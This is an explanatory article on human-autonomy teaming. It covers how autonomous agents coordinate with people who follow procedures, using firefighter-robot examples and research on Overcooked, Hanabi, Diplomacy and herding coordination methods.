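# Human-autonomy teaming: how autonomous agents should work with people who follow tactics and procedures

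## What is a human-autonomy team, and what do tactics and guidelines do for it?

A human-autonomy team is a group in which at least one person and one autonomous agent depend on each other's work to reach a common goal. An autonomous agent is a machine that chooses its own actions within a role, without a person directing each step, such as a robot that searches part of a burning building, a program that handles part of the work at an operations desk, or a drone that flies as wingman to a piloted aircraft. Researchers also use "human-AI team" and "human-agent team" to mean much the same thing. In many fields where such teams are of interest, including aviation, shipping and rescue work, people already follow procedures such as tactics, checklists, operating instructions and rules of engagement, so an agent that joins them has to work with those procedures as well as with the people.

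Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish autonomy from automation, which does a narrow job that a designer programmed in advance, such as holding an aircraft on a set heading. An autonomous machine has some authority to direct its own actions and some ability to handle situations nobody designed it for. They acknowledge that the line depends partly on how people see the machine, since all machines run on algorithms. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Coactive Design: Why Interdependence Must Shape Autonomy*, offer an easier distinction to use, between self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control while doing it. One robot might be able to search a whole floor unaided but have orders to ask before it opens a door, while another might be free to act without asking but need help on the stairs.

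The older arrangement between people and capable machines is supervisory control, a term from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. A person assigns tasks to one or more machines, monitors them, and steps in when something goes wrong. The machine has a task but no role of its own. Nobody relies on it to notice that a colleague is in trouble, and it takes no account of what the person is doing. In a team, each party has to shape its work around the other's. A team can still have a leader, as a fire crew has an officer. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the point with two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms and so are not performing a duet, however well they play.

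### The ten-level scale, and what it leaves out

For decades engineers have described machines like these with a single number, on a scale that goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the version that later work mostly uses, the computer gives no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers the person a full set of options (2), a short list (3) or a single suggestion (4). At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs the person always (7), only if asked (8) or only if it decides to (9). At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier review in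 setting the minimum for a team member at level 5 or 6.

One problem with the scale is that an agent can have a lot of authority over one part of a job and little over another. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that authority may differ across gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Engineers can easily fix this by giving each stage its own level.

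That repair leaves a deeper problem: a level records how a decision is split between person and machine, but not what either needs from the other. Two search robots at level 7 would both act and then report, but one might send "floor searched" and the other "floor searched except a locked storeroom". Only the second report gives a human partner a reason to go back and force the storeroom door.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, call the idea of clearly separated levels a myth. Several of them also developed Coactive Design, so their judgment is hardly independent. But Jamieson and Skraaning, who are outside that group, agree with another critic that models of this kind may describe operators in complex systems poorly and that their predictions can fail to match what happens. The scale is a poor guide to building a team, though it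 is still useful for stating how much authority an agent has over a decision.

In a second paper titled *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) put interdependence at the centre instead. They define it as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage the dependencies in joint work. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the job cannot go ahead without help, as when a robot has no means of opening a door. Others are soft, meaning the help is never strictly necessary, as with a warning to watch a step or word that someone is running late. They suggest that good teams differ from great ones mostly in how they handle soft dependencies, which a designer will miss by looking only for gaps in the machine's abilities.

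### Observability, predictability and directability

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) gives two basic requirements for an agent that people are to depend on. People must be able to see what the agent is doing and about to do, and they must be able to redirect it. Johnson and colleagues use three requirements and apply each to the person as well as the machine.

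Observability means that each party can see what matters about the other's state and its knowledge of the task. An aircraft crew may lack it when ice builds up on one wing, because automation can compensate for the uneven lift without any sign to the crew. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes how the crew then learns of the trouble only when the automation is close to its limit, and takes over late and unprepared.

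Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around. Johnson and colleagues built an operator's screen for a humanoid robot. The screen showed a virtual arm, green if the robot could reach the position and red if it could not, so the operator knew what a command would do before giving it.

Directability is the ability to change what the other party does, and to accept such changes in turn. The same robot shows why it matters. In 2013 the team entered a simulated disaster-response contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a remote operator had to get the robot to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. The team first tried to automate the grasp by replaying a recording of one successful attempt. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it during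 playback. The team then played the script one step at a time and displayed each step in advance. The operator could now see a bad grasp coming, but could only abort and write a new script. The version that worked let the operator alter, repeat or skip a step.

Over five contest runs, the team used about ten scripts per run, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. The operator made an average of seven corrections per run. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, and the team recovered from all eight. It won the contest with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is the designers' own account of a winning entry, and the teams differed in many ways, so the ranking is weak evidence for the method. The three versions of the script are better evidence because the robot and task stayed the same while the operator's ability to see and act changed.

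More of each is not always better, because signals take time to send and attention to read. Johnson and colleagues aim for only enough to support the work. The requirements can also conflict with other good qualities. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps adapting to its operator becomes harder to predict, which may make the operator reluctant to adapt to it.

### What procedures do for people

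Crews that have worked together for years predict each other's actions from experience. Most organisations cannot rely on this, because people leave, change shifts and fill in for one another. Klein, Woods and colleagues observe that organisations with high turnover write procedures to make up for the experience their members do not share. A relief officer who has never met the rest of the watch can take over because everyone learned the same routine.

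A procedure also records what earlier crews learned, often through mistakes. For example, if a crew once found that doing one step early blocks a later one, the written order now prevents this even if nobody on shift remembers the case. But the reasons for the steps tend to get lost, which causes problems when the steps don't fit the situation.

A shared routine also lets teammates predict one another without talking. Klein and colleagues point out that people who share a script can learn something from what a partner is *not* doing. If the routine has a ship's lookout report every vessel in sight, a quiet lookout means there are no vessels in sight. A robot that stays silent because nobody programmed it to report will therefore give people who know the routine the impression that it has found nothing.

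Procedures also assign responsibility. If the search plan gives the upper floor to one firefighter, that firefighter is accountable for any room left unchecked there, and nobody else uses air going back to look. Without such an assignment, a crew can search one room twice and miss another because each member is sure that somebody else searched it.

"Procedure" covers several things, including tactics and checklists, that leave very different amounts to judgement. A tactic is a way of arranging people and moves to reach a short-term aim in a certain kind of situation, such as searching a smoke-filled floor by keeping one hand on the wall. Somebody has to choose the tactic and adapt it to the building. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) similarly describes tactical operations as coordinated work in a limited area and time that relies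 on quick decisions and adaptation. A checklist leaves almost nothing to judgement. It lists items to do or confirm, usually in a set order, and mainly keeps people from forgetting steps, such as checking a firefighter's air, radio and lamp before entry. Klein and colleagues mention accidents in which air traffic controllers interrupted pilots partway through a flight checklist and the pilots then missed critical steps.

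A standing rule, such as "Leave the building when your low-air alarm sounds", applies whenever its condition holds, without a new order, until someone with authority withdraws it. An order given with its intent applies to a single occasion and states both the task and its purpose, as in "Search the upper floor before the ladder crew arrives, so that they know which windows to go to." If the ladder crew turns back, the searchers can work out that the deadline no longer applies, which they could not do if they had been told only to "search the upper floor by ten past".

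Ordinary automation can run a checklist if it can sense the items. An agent following a standing rule must also recognise when the rule's condition occurs, and an agent given an order and its intent must also be able to act on that intent when the order's wording no longer fits the situation.

### The quarrel over "teammate"

Some researchers doubt that "team" is the right word. Human teamwork rests on what Klein, Woods and colleagues call a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. They wrote in 2004 that no automation that existed then or was expected soon could fully enter into it. They thought an agent might some day, at best, be a team member in the way a young child or a novice can be, taking things literally, missing nuance and anticipating poorly. The practical worry is that a person who hears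 "teammate" will expect the agent to keep the whole compact, and will stop checking its work.

Part of this account is out of date, because agents built on large language models now hold conversations and carry out long tasks with software tools. Yurrita and colleagues argue that ordinary language makes it easier for people and agents to establish common ground, but Mirsky and colleagues warn that fluent interaction does not by itself establish shared understanding or sensible delegation. If anything, fluency makes the old worry more serious, because a machine that talks like a colleague encourages people to expect from it what they would expect from a colleague.

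A second complaint is that the word covers too much. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers by how the teams in them worked and found five distinct types. In one study, a person and a face-recognition system decided whom to let into a building; in another, two people and an AI flew reconnaissance missions. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over safely from one type to another, and they ask how anyone could use the current definitions to tell an AI teammate from an AI tool.

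The best reply is that interdependence matters, not the label. Johnson and colleagues use the example of a railway engine and a cargo car. The car needs the engine to move and the engine needs the car to carry cargo, so the coupling has to suit both. For design this seems right, because a designer can work out what people and machines need from each other without first settling the machine's nature. But interdependence alone is too broad to define a team, since it would include the cargo car, so the definition at the start also requires an agent that chooses its own actions within a role. The label can also still create false expectations, so training has to make plain which parts of the compact the machine can keep.

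### A firefighter, a robot and two wings

A firefighter and a robot arrive at a building with two wings, one on either side of the entrance hall. Someone may be inside, but nobody knows where. Under the written procedure, the firefighter goes left and the robot goes right. The opposite assignment would work just as well if both expected it, so the procedure is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to coordinate that works because everyone expects it. If the firefighter and the robot expect different assignments, they could both search the same wing and leave the other unsearched.

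On an uneventful search they would hardly interact. This would be a case of "pooled" interdependence, one of Hughes and Habli's categories, in which each member adds to the result without dealing with the others. By the duet test, it is barely joint work. It becomes joint when something goes wrong in one wing that affects the other, so a design that covers only uneventful searches leaves out most of the problem.

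Suppose the robot learned to search by practising with copies of itself, and the copies settled on going left. It may search very well and still follow the firefighter into the left wing. So the agent has to fit in with how its human partners already work, which is a different skill from being good at the task.

Next, suppose the robot finds the right-hand corridor blocked. The firefighter hears nothing and assumes the search is going to plan. The two need enough shared knowledge of the building and of each other to interpret silence the same way, and the robot needs a way to judge when to speak up.

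The written rule may be ambiguous. If the pair come in by the back door, "right" points to the other wing, and it is unclear whether the author meant the robot's right or the wing on the right of the plan. An agent that follows rules has to turn such sentences into something it can act on, and it needs some basis for departing from them when following them would defeat their purpose.

Finally, the commander, the person with authority to direct the agent, may order the robot into the left wing just as its microphones pick up a faint sound from the right. The commander may know something the robot does not, or may not have heard the sound. The robot has to report what it heard and still defer to the commander's decision. Mirsky and colleagues observe that people usually specify the result they want from an agent far more clearly than who may make decisions along the way.

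## Why should the agent play its partners' way, and how can it learn to?

On 20 August 2020 a program built by Heron Systems, a defence contractor in Maryland, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The match was the finale of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a DARPA contest between eight AI systems that had learned air combat in simulation. According to *Round One* (2020), a news report by the Center for Public Integrity, the program turned straight at its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The pilot, whom DARPA identified only by the call sign "Banger", had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade these attacks, but never fired a shot.

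American military pilots normally may not fly like this against each other in training. The rules forbid head-on passes and keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart. These rules prevent accidents and are also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris.

The tactic was very effective at winning simulated fights. Heron's agent scored 213 kills against the other programs and lost 16 times. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by the runner-up's developers, reports that their agent also went 5–0, against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

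But the agent had no teammate. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the trials, says they were meant to build trust in autonomous systems for air combat, and the same programme later put agents in a real jet, the X-62A. A pilot with Heron's agent as a wingman would have to guess where it was about to go, and would guess wrong because of years of training about spacing. A contest can't reveal this problem, because confusing an opponent helps the agent.

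### When the written plan beats the faster one

The firefighter and the robot from the previous section face a simple version of the same problem. The written procedure sends the firefighter left and the robot right. Suppose the left wing is larger and the robot is faster, so swapping wings would save time. If they both go to the same wing, they have to search the other one afterwards. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

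| | Firefighter follows the procedure (left) | Firefighter uses the new plan (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot follows the procedure (right) | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Robot uses the new plan (left) | 16 minutes | 8 minutes |

Game theorists call a pair of choices an equilibrium if neither party can do better by changing only its own choice. This table has two equilibria: both parties following the procedure, and both following the new plan. A convention is an equilibrium that people have settled on. The new plan is better for everyone, but the robot cannot get the 8 minutes by itself.

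If the robot has to choose at once, it should follow the procedure if it thinks the firefighter is more than about 57% likely to do so. Let *p* be the chance that the firefighter follows the procedure. If the robot follows it too, the search takes an average of 10*p* + 16(1 − *p*) = 16 − 6*p* minutes. If the robot uses the new plan, the average is 16*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 + 8*p* minutes. The procedure is faster when 16 − 6*p* < 8 + 8*p*, which simplifies to *p* > 4/7, or about 57%.

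With a well-drilled firefighter (*p* = 0.95), the procedure takes 10.3 minutes on average and the new plan takes 15.6. With a complete stranger (*p* = 0.5), the procedure averages 13 minutes and the new plan 12. The procedure is the right choice with the trained firefighter because training gives the robot good evidence about what the firefighter will do, not because the procedure is better in itself.

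Even if the new plan took only 2 minutes, the robot should still follow the procedure whenever *p* is above 70%. If someone inside can survive for only 12 minutes, all that matters is avoiding a mismatch, so the robot should do whatever the firefighter is more likely to expect.

### Why practice with copies goes wrong

Many of the strongest game-playing programs learned by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. This works in competitive games even though the program never trains with people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small examples to explain why it fails in cooperative games. In the competitive example, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and takes the move that guarantees 3 points, but the person blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative example, the agent assumes a perfect partner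 and takes the move that could lead to 8 points, but the person does something else and the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

Agents trained with copies of themselves also develop private conventions. Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own, and use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents by the same self-play method, varying the network design and the random starting point. Each agent scored about 24 out of a possible 25 with its training partner, but the average fell to 2.5 when the agents were paired with one another. In one pair, an agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

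"Zero-shot coordination" in that title is the field's name for working with a new partner without practising together first. People do this by following shared procedures. An agent needs its own source of information about how its partners play, and the methods below differ mainly in which source they use.

### Training with a stand-in for the human partner

Carroll and colleagues used recordings of people and ran their test in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish, and both receive the same reward. The game is easy to understand, but the cooks constantly get in each other's way.

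The researchers first recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games for each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in two and trained one network on each half to predict what a person would do next, a technique called behaviour cloning. One network, the human proxy, stood in for a person during training. The agent played many games with it and learned by trial and error which actions led to more soup. The researchers kept the other network to test the agent with a partner it had not trained with.

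They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played with one kind of agent. The agent that had trained with the proxy scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. In some kitchens, people playing with it did significantly better than pairs of people.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually relied on everyone walking round in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot, and would stand waiting for soup from it while a person filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the proxy used both pots, and when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the route the person chose.

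An agent trained this way depends on the quality of its proxy. The cloned players sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, and the researchers had to add a rule that made them move at random. The agent did less well in the two kitchens where the proxy was a very poor model of people. The proxy also never learned during a game, so the agent had no practice with a partner who adapted to it, as real people do.

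More recordings help, where they exist. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers proxies for human Hanabi players, built from a large collection of human games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of games at more than 147,000. The 2025 paper still says that only direct play with people can finally validate the proxies, and that the field badly needs methods that work with limited human data. Rescue services are in a harder position, since nobody has that many recordings of a two-member team searching a building.

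### Training with many partners, in many places

Another approach uses no human data and trains the agent with so many different partners that a person's behaviour is not very unfamiliar to it. The best-known version is fictitious co-play, which *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced and tested in Overcooked.

The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers trained 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents settled on different conventions because each began from a different random starting point. The researchers saved three versions of each agent, from before training, halfway through and the end, which gave them 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. In the second stage, a new agent learned to do as well as it could with all of them. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

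In a study with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games, teams with this agent delivered more soup than teams with any of the alternatives, and people preferred it as a partner. One alternative had trained with a human proxy, but that proxy was built from only five recorded games per kitchen, so the result is weak evidence about proxies built from plentiful data.

The clumsy partners were essential to training. When the researchers left out the early versions and kept only the fully trained ones, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that moved at random. Differences of convention seem to be only part of the problem. People are also slow, distracted or new to the job, and an agent trained only with experts handles this badly. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also supports training with weaker partners.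 Its agents trained with a range of deliberately imperfect partners and then coordinated well with people in a 40-person Overcooked study, although scores with people were generally lower than scores with other agents.

Almost all of this research tests the agent in the same kitchen where it trained, which is a weakness because a fire crew, for example, works in a new building almost every time. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with new partners, and say that nearly all of them vary only the partner.

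One method varies both the partners and the kitchens. A pool of partners first learns by self-play in computer-generated kitchens, and the agent then trains with this pool, also in many kitchens. At each step, the agent must also predict what the kitchen will look like next, which requires some idea of what its partner is about to do.

Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with this agent and five others in two standard kitchens. Their agent had never seen either kitchen, while four of its competitors, including fictitious co-play, had trained in them. It still had the highest average score, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. In a simpler game, where two players had to choose the same one of two places to go, an agent that had trained in varied layouts but only with copies of itself scored about half as much with new partners in new layouts. Training in varied places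 therefore does not remove the need to train with varied partners. This is the most relevant result for teams that work in unfamiliar places, though a simulated kitchen is very different from a burning building.

### Avoiding choices that depend on luck

Other-play, a method from Hu, Lerer and colleagues, needs neither human data nor a pool of partners. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and win 1 point if they choose the same one. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the chance of a match is one in ten. Suppose one lever is instead worth only 0.9 points. If the strangers choose among the other nine, they match one time in nine and win 0.11 points on average. If both choose the 0.9-point lever, they win 0.9 points every time. Self-play never finds this solution, because two copies of the same agent can always agree on one of the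 levers worth 1 point.

In this method, the designer first lists the task's symmetries, which are the ways to relabel it without changing anything important. In Hanabi, for example, swapping red and blue throughout leaves the game the same. During training, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game, so a convention like "hint red to mean discard" is useless, because the partner may see that hint as blue. The agents therefore learn only strategies that work whichever relabelling the partner sees.

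Other-play raised the average score between separately trained Hanabi agents from 2.5 to 15.3. With a stronger base method, it raised the score from 17.7 to 22.1. Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The test was small and the researchers called it preliminary, but both agents played the same decks, and the other-play agent won 15 of the 20 comparisons and tied two.

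Other-play treats left and right as interchangeable labels and avoids any plan that depends on them, which limits its use in teams with procedures. In the building with two wings, the robot would avoid "I go right" and do something like wait to see where the firefighter goes. But the crew has already settled who goes where by writing "robot right" in the procedure. An agent that ignores the labels discards the information its partners rely on most. Other-play is therefore best suited to the parts of a job that no procedure covers.

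### Working out which partner has turned up

In the approaches described so far, the agent's strategy is fixed before it meets its partner, though it may react to what the partner does. In ad hoc teamwork, the agent learns about its partner during the job. Hu, Lerer and colleagues give the example of a robot that joins an existing group to play football. Carroll and colleagues suggested doing this by building several human proxies, modelled on different people, and using the one that best fits the agent's current partner.

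Bayes' rule is the standard way to do the fitting. Suppose the robot's model has two types of firefighter. Those trained at station A follow the written procedure 90% of the time, and those trained at station B, which uses the new plan, follow the written procedure 10% of the time. The robot has no information about which station sent this firefighter, so it starts at even odds. That makes *p* 0.5, which is below the 4/7 threshold, so the robot should choose the new plan.

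Now the firefighter glances left on the way in. Suppose 80% of firefighters from station A do this and 20% of those from station B. The chance that this firefighter is from station A rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80%. The chance that this firefighter follows the procedure is now 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. This is above 4/7, so the glance changes the robot's best choice to going right.

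The robot might do even better by waiting. Suppose it can stand in the hall for one minute, see which way the firefighter goes, and take the other wing. The search then takes 11 minutes if the firefighter follows the procedure and 9 if not, or 9 + 2*p* on average. That is faster than choosing either wing immediately when *p* is between 1/6 and 7/8. So a robot that can watch first should follow the procedure without watching only when *p* is above 7/8. But the firefighter may also be waiting to see where the robot goes, and a procedure saves both of them that minute.

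The hard part in practice is choosing the list of types. If the real partner resembles none of them, an agent using Bayes' rule will still become confident in whichever type is least wrong. Recent agents avoid an explicit list and learn to recognise partners from experience. When Zhang and colleagues examined the inner workings of their agent, they found that it had formed an estimate of its partner's skill and could predict an AI partner's next movement well above chance. The agent had not been instructed to estimate skill, but doing so helped it predict what would happen in the kitchen.

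### Charging the agent for unfamiliar play

An agent that simply imitates people will be familiar to its partners but no better than the people it copied. An agent that only maximises reward may be brilliant and impossible to follow. A family of methods combines the two aims in one formula. The agent maximises

average reward − λ × KL(agent's strategy ‖ human model).

The human model is usually a behaviour-cloned network. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for an action to the human model's, averaged over the actions the agent takes. It is zero if the agent acts exactly as people do, and large if the agent often does something that people almost never do. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily the agent is penalised for this divergence.

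For a single decision, the best strategy under this formula chooses each action with probability proportional to the human model's probability for it times e raised to the power of (expected reward ÷ λ). Suppose people in the robot's position would follow the procedure 90% of the time, but the robot estimates that the new plan would save a minute. If λ is 5, the robot follows the procedure 88% of the time, nearly the human rate. This falls to 77% if λ is 1 and 14% if λ is 0.25.

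*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a planning method of this kind called piKL. It has been most successful in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 200-game tournament, played without messages, between two agents and 62 people. Both agents had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

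Cicero, an agent from Meta, used piKL in the full game with negotiation. As Meta AI (2022) explains, Cicero first predicted everyone's moves from the conversation so far. It then repeatedly adjusted these predictions towards moves with higher expected value, while keeping them close to the original predictions.

Diplomacy is a weak test of teamwork, though, because players cooperate to win alone. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Cicero won 20 of 24 games against people who knew that a machine was playing. Each game had two to four people, with copies of Cicero in the other seats, so a copy would often have won just because there were several of them. In the same experiment, Cicero could no longer pass as human once people knew to look for it. This matters less for a team than it might seem, because an agent can be easy to predict even when it is obviously a machine.

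Hanabi is a better test. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used a range of λ values to model players of different skill, then trained an agent to be a good partner for all of them. It kept both the models and the agent close to the same cloned human player so that neither drifted away from human conventions. The agent did better than expert players at teaming with a varied group of people.

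A penalty like this would have changed the AlphaDogfight agent. A human model based on pilots who keep 500 feet apart would give almost no probability to a head-on pass at 100 feet, so the penalty for flying one would be high. But an agent that expects enough reward will fly it anyway, so the designer needs a separately enforced constraint for any limit that must hold whatever the reward. The penalty is also the same whether the agent abandons a convention or a bad habit.

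### Telling the agent which convention to use

Some crews have written procedures that an agent could learn from, but none of these methods uses them. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, kept the idea of a penalty but replaced the human model with a language model given an instruction.

The researchers tried this in Hanabi, where experienced players often agree that colour hints mean "play this card" and number hints mean "save this card", or the reverse, which works equally well. They wrote an instruction for each convention, for example that the agent should play its cards when its partner tells it their colour. They gave a language model the instruction and the partner's last move, and asked whether the agent should take each possible action. Then they trained an agent to score well while favouring the actions that got a "yes".

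The language model, from the GPT-3.5 generation, couldn't play Hanabi well, but it only had to nudge the agent towards one convention. The agent learned the rest by trial and error. When playing with copies of themselves, the resulting agents scored about as well as agents trained without an instruction, and they relied much more on the kind of hint they had been told to use.

Ten people then played with the agents. When they had not seen the agent's instruction, they averaged 7.8 points, slightly below the 9.8 they got with an ordinary agent. When they had seen it, they averaged 18.7, and the share of games that ended in failure fell from six in ten to one in ten. The sample is very small, but the effect is large. Training the agent to follow a convention helped the team only when the people knew the convention too. With a written procedure, the crew already knows the convention, provided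 that they actually follow it.

Three years later, language models can do much more of the work. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents (language models that write and run programs) a description of a game and up to two hours to write a strategy for playing it with unknown partners. The agents tested each draft by having it play with a copy of itself, then revised it. The finished strategy was an ordinary program that ran without the language model.

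For Hanabi, some of the coding agents also received the H-group conventions, a guide that human players wrote for one another. The researchers paired the agents' programs with a bot that follows these conventions and scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. The best earlier methods, which had learned without the guide, scored between 4 and 6 with this bot. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 without the guide and 20.3 with it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the guide raised the score from 7.4 to 18.5.

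The guide helped less with other partners. With bots trained on records of human games, it raised the scores of two language models and lowered those of the other two, including Fable's, from 19.3 to 18.2. This makes sense because those human players did not all follow the guide, and a written convention helps the agent predict what its partner will do only if the partner uses it.

Chirra and colleagues got the best results by training a neural network through self-play while penalising it for differing from the program that Fable or GPT-6 Astra had written. These networks scored about 22 with the convention-following bot, more than the bot scores with itself. With the bots trained on human games, they scored 21 to 22, compared with 19.7 for the best earlier method.

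The coding agents also did well where there was no guide. Agents from separate runs of the same method played together in six kitchens of Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game. Fictitious co-play scored between 1 and 46 points, other-play between −11 and 62, and Fable's programs between 130 and 218. Some kitchens require partners to settle on a convention while they play, and the programs managed this by signalling a choice and revising it if the partner did something else.

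Part of this success may come from what the models learned in training, since all four could reproduce most of the H-group conventions without the guide. But GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens and still beat every earlier method in them. The more serious limitation is that every partner in these tests was a program. Unlike a person, a bot that follows a guide never forgets it or decides to make an exception. Chirra and colleagues warn against reading their scores as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

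### A direct comparison: herding with a human partner

Few experiments compare the methods above with live partners, and even fewer include the simplest option, which is to work out the rule that people use and program it. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (Bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, November 2026) made this comparison. In the study, 62 students each worked with one of three agents to herd virtual cows into a circle in the middle of a field. The cows stood still until a herder came within 10 metres and then moved away, so the herders had to approach from behind to drive them towards the circle.

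All three agents walked using the same model, which was based on human movement. They differed only in how they chose which cow to go for next.

The first agent played with 22 participants and followed a rule the researchers had derived from watching people. It picked the cow at the smallest angle from its own position, leaving those closer to its partner. If two cows were nearly in line with the circle, it went for the farther one and collected the nearer one on the way back. In earlier work with one herder and three cows, this rule predicted the order people chose in about 79% of trials.

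The self-play agent and the "human-sensitive" agent each worked with 20 participants. The self-play agent learned by trial and error alongside other learning agents. It earned reward for each cow in the circle and lost reward for escapes and elapsed time. The human-sensitive agent had the same network and rewards but trained alongside the rule-following agent, which stood in for a human partner. It never trained with people or recordings of them.

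Each participant did 24 trials with three, four or five cows, and the researchers analysed the last 18. They scored how closely each agent's sequence of choices matched those of people who had done the same trials in human pairs, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The table compares the agents' average scores.

| Cows | Rule above self-play | Rule above human-sensitive | Human-sensitive above self-play |
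|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.014 | no significant difference |
| 4 | 0.023 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.031 |

The agents ranked in the same order on how much their paths across the field overlapped with typical human paths. Over all trials, the rule-following agent's overlap was 0.069 higher than the human-sensitive agent's and 0.118 higher than the self-play agent's.

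These results measure resemblance to human pairs, not how fast the teams finished, so they can't show that the rule-following agent was the more effective partner. The researchers also expected it to lead, because its rule came from human play in this task. The more informative result is that practising with a rule-based stand-in moved a learning agent towards human choices, most clearly with five cows, where there were the most choices to make. The gaps are still small on a scale from 0 to 1.

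The participants adapted to all three agents. Their paths did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did their choices with three or four cows. With five cows, people with the rule-following agent chose more like human pairs than people with the human-sensitive agent did, a difference of 0.052. People with the self-play agent did not differ significantly from either group, even though that agent was the least human-like. The researchers suggest that people compensated for the self-play agent's choices. They also speculate that people with the human-sensitive agent may have seen it as capable and let it choose.

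The study shows that a short rule, which people can read and check, can compete strongly with an agent trained for 150 million steps. But designers have to study carefully how people work to find such a rule, and more complicated jobs may not have one.

### Should people learn the agent's way instead?

If people adapt this readily, perhaps the agent should use the best strategy available and let its partners adjust. Carroll and colleagues saw some of this in Overcooked, where their self-play agents kept to one route out of a cramped kitchen even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. Hu and Sadigh's ten players benefited from an unfamiliar agent's convention after reading a short instruction. The firefighter and robot also stand to gain from the 8-minute plan.

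An agent that imitates people also copies their mistakes, and it usually can't do better than they do. If a crew has fallen into a wasteful routine, an agent trained to stay close to that routine will help preserve it.

That objection is right about imitation, but most of the methods here don't ask the agent to imitate. Carroll and colleagues' agent trained alongside a model of people and learned to respond well to what they were likely to do, including their errors. This is why it could beat human pairs. An agent can go right because the firefighter expects it to, and still search its own wing faster and more thoroughly than a person would. It needs to match people only on the choices their own actions depend on, and can outperform them on the rest.

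How much people gain by adapting is less clear. In the Overcooked studies in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game as they developed shared strategies. People who played with an AI partner tended to take over delivering dishes and leave the onions to the agent, but this change of role made no visible difference to the team's score.

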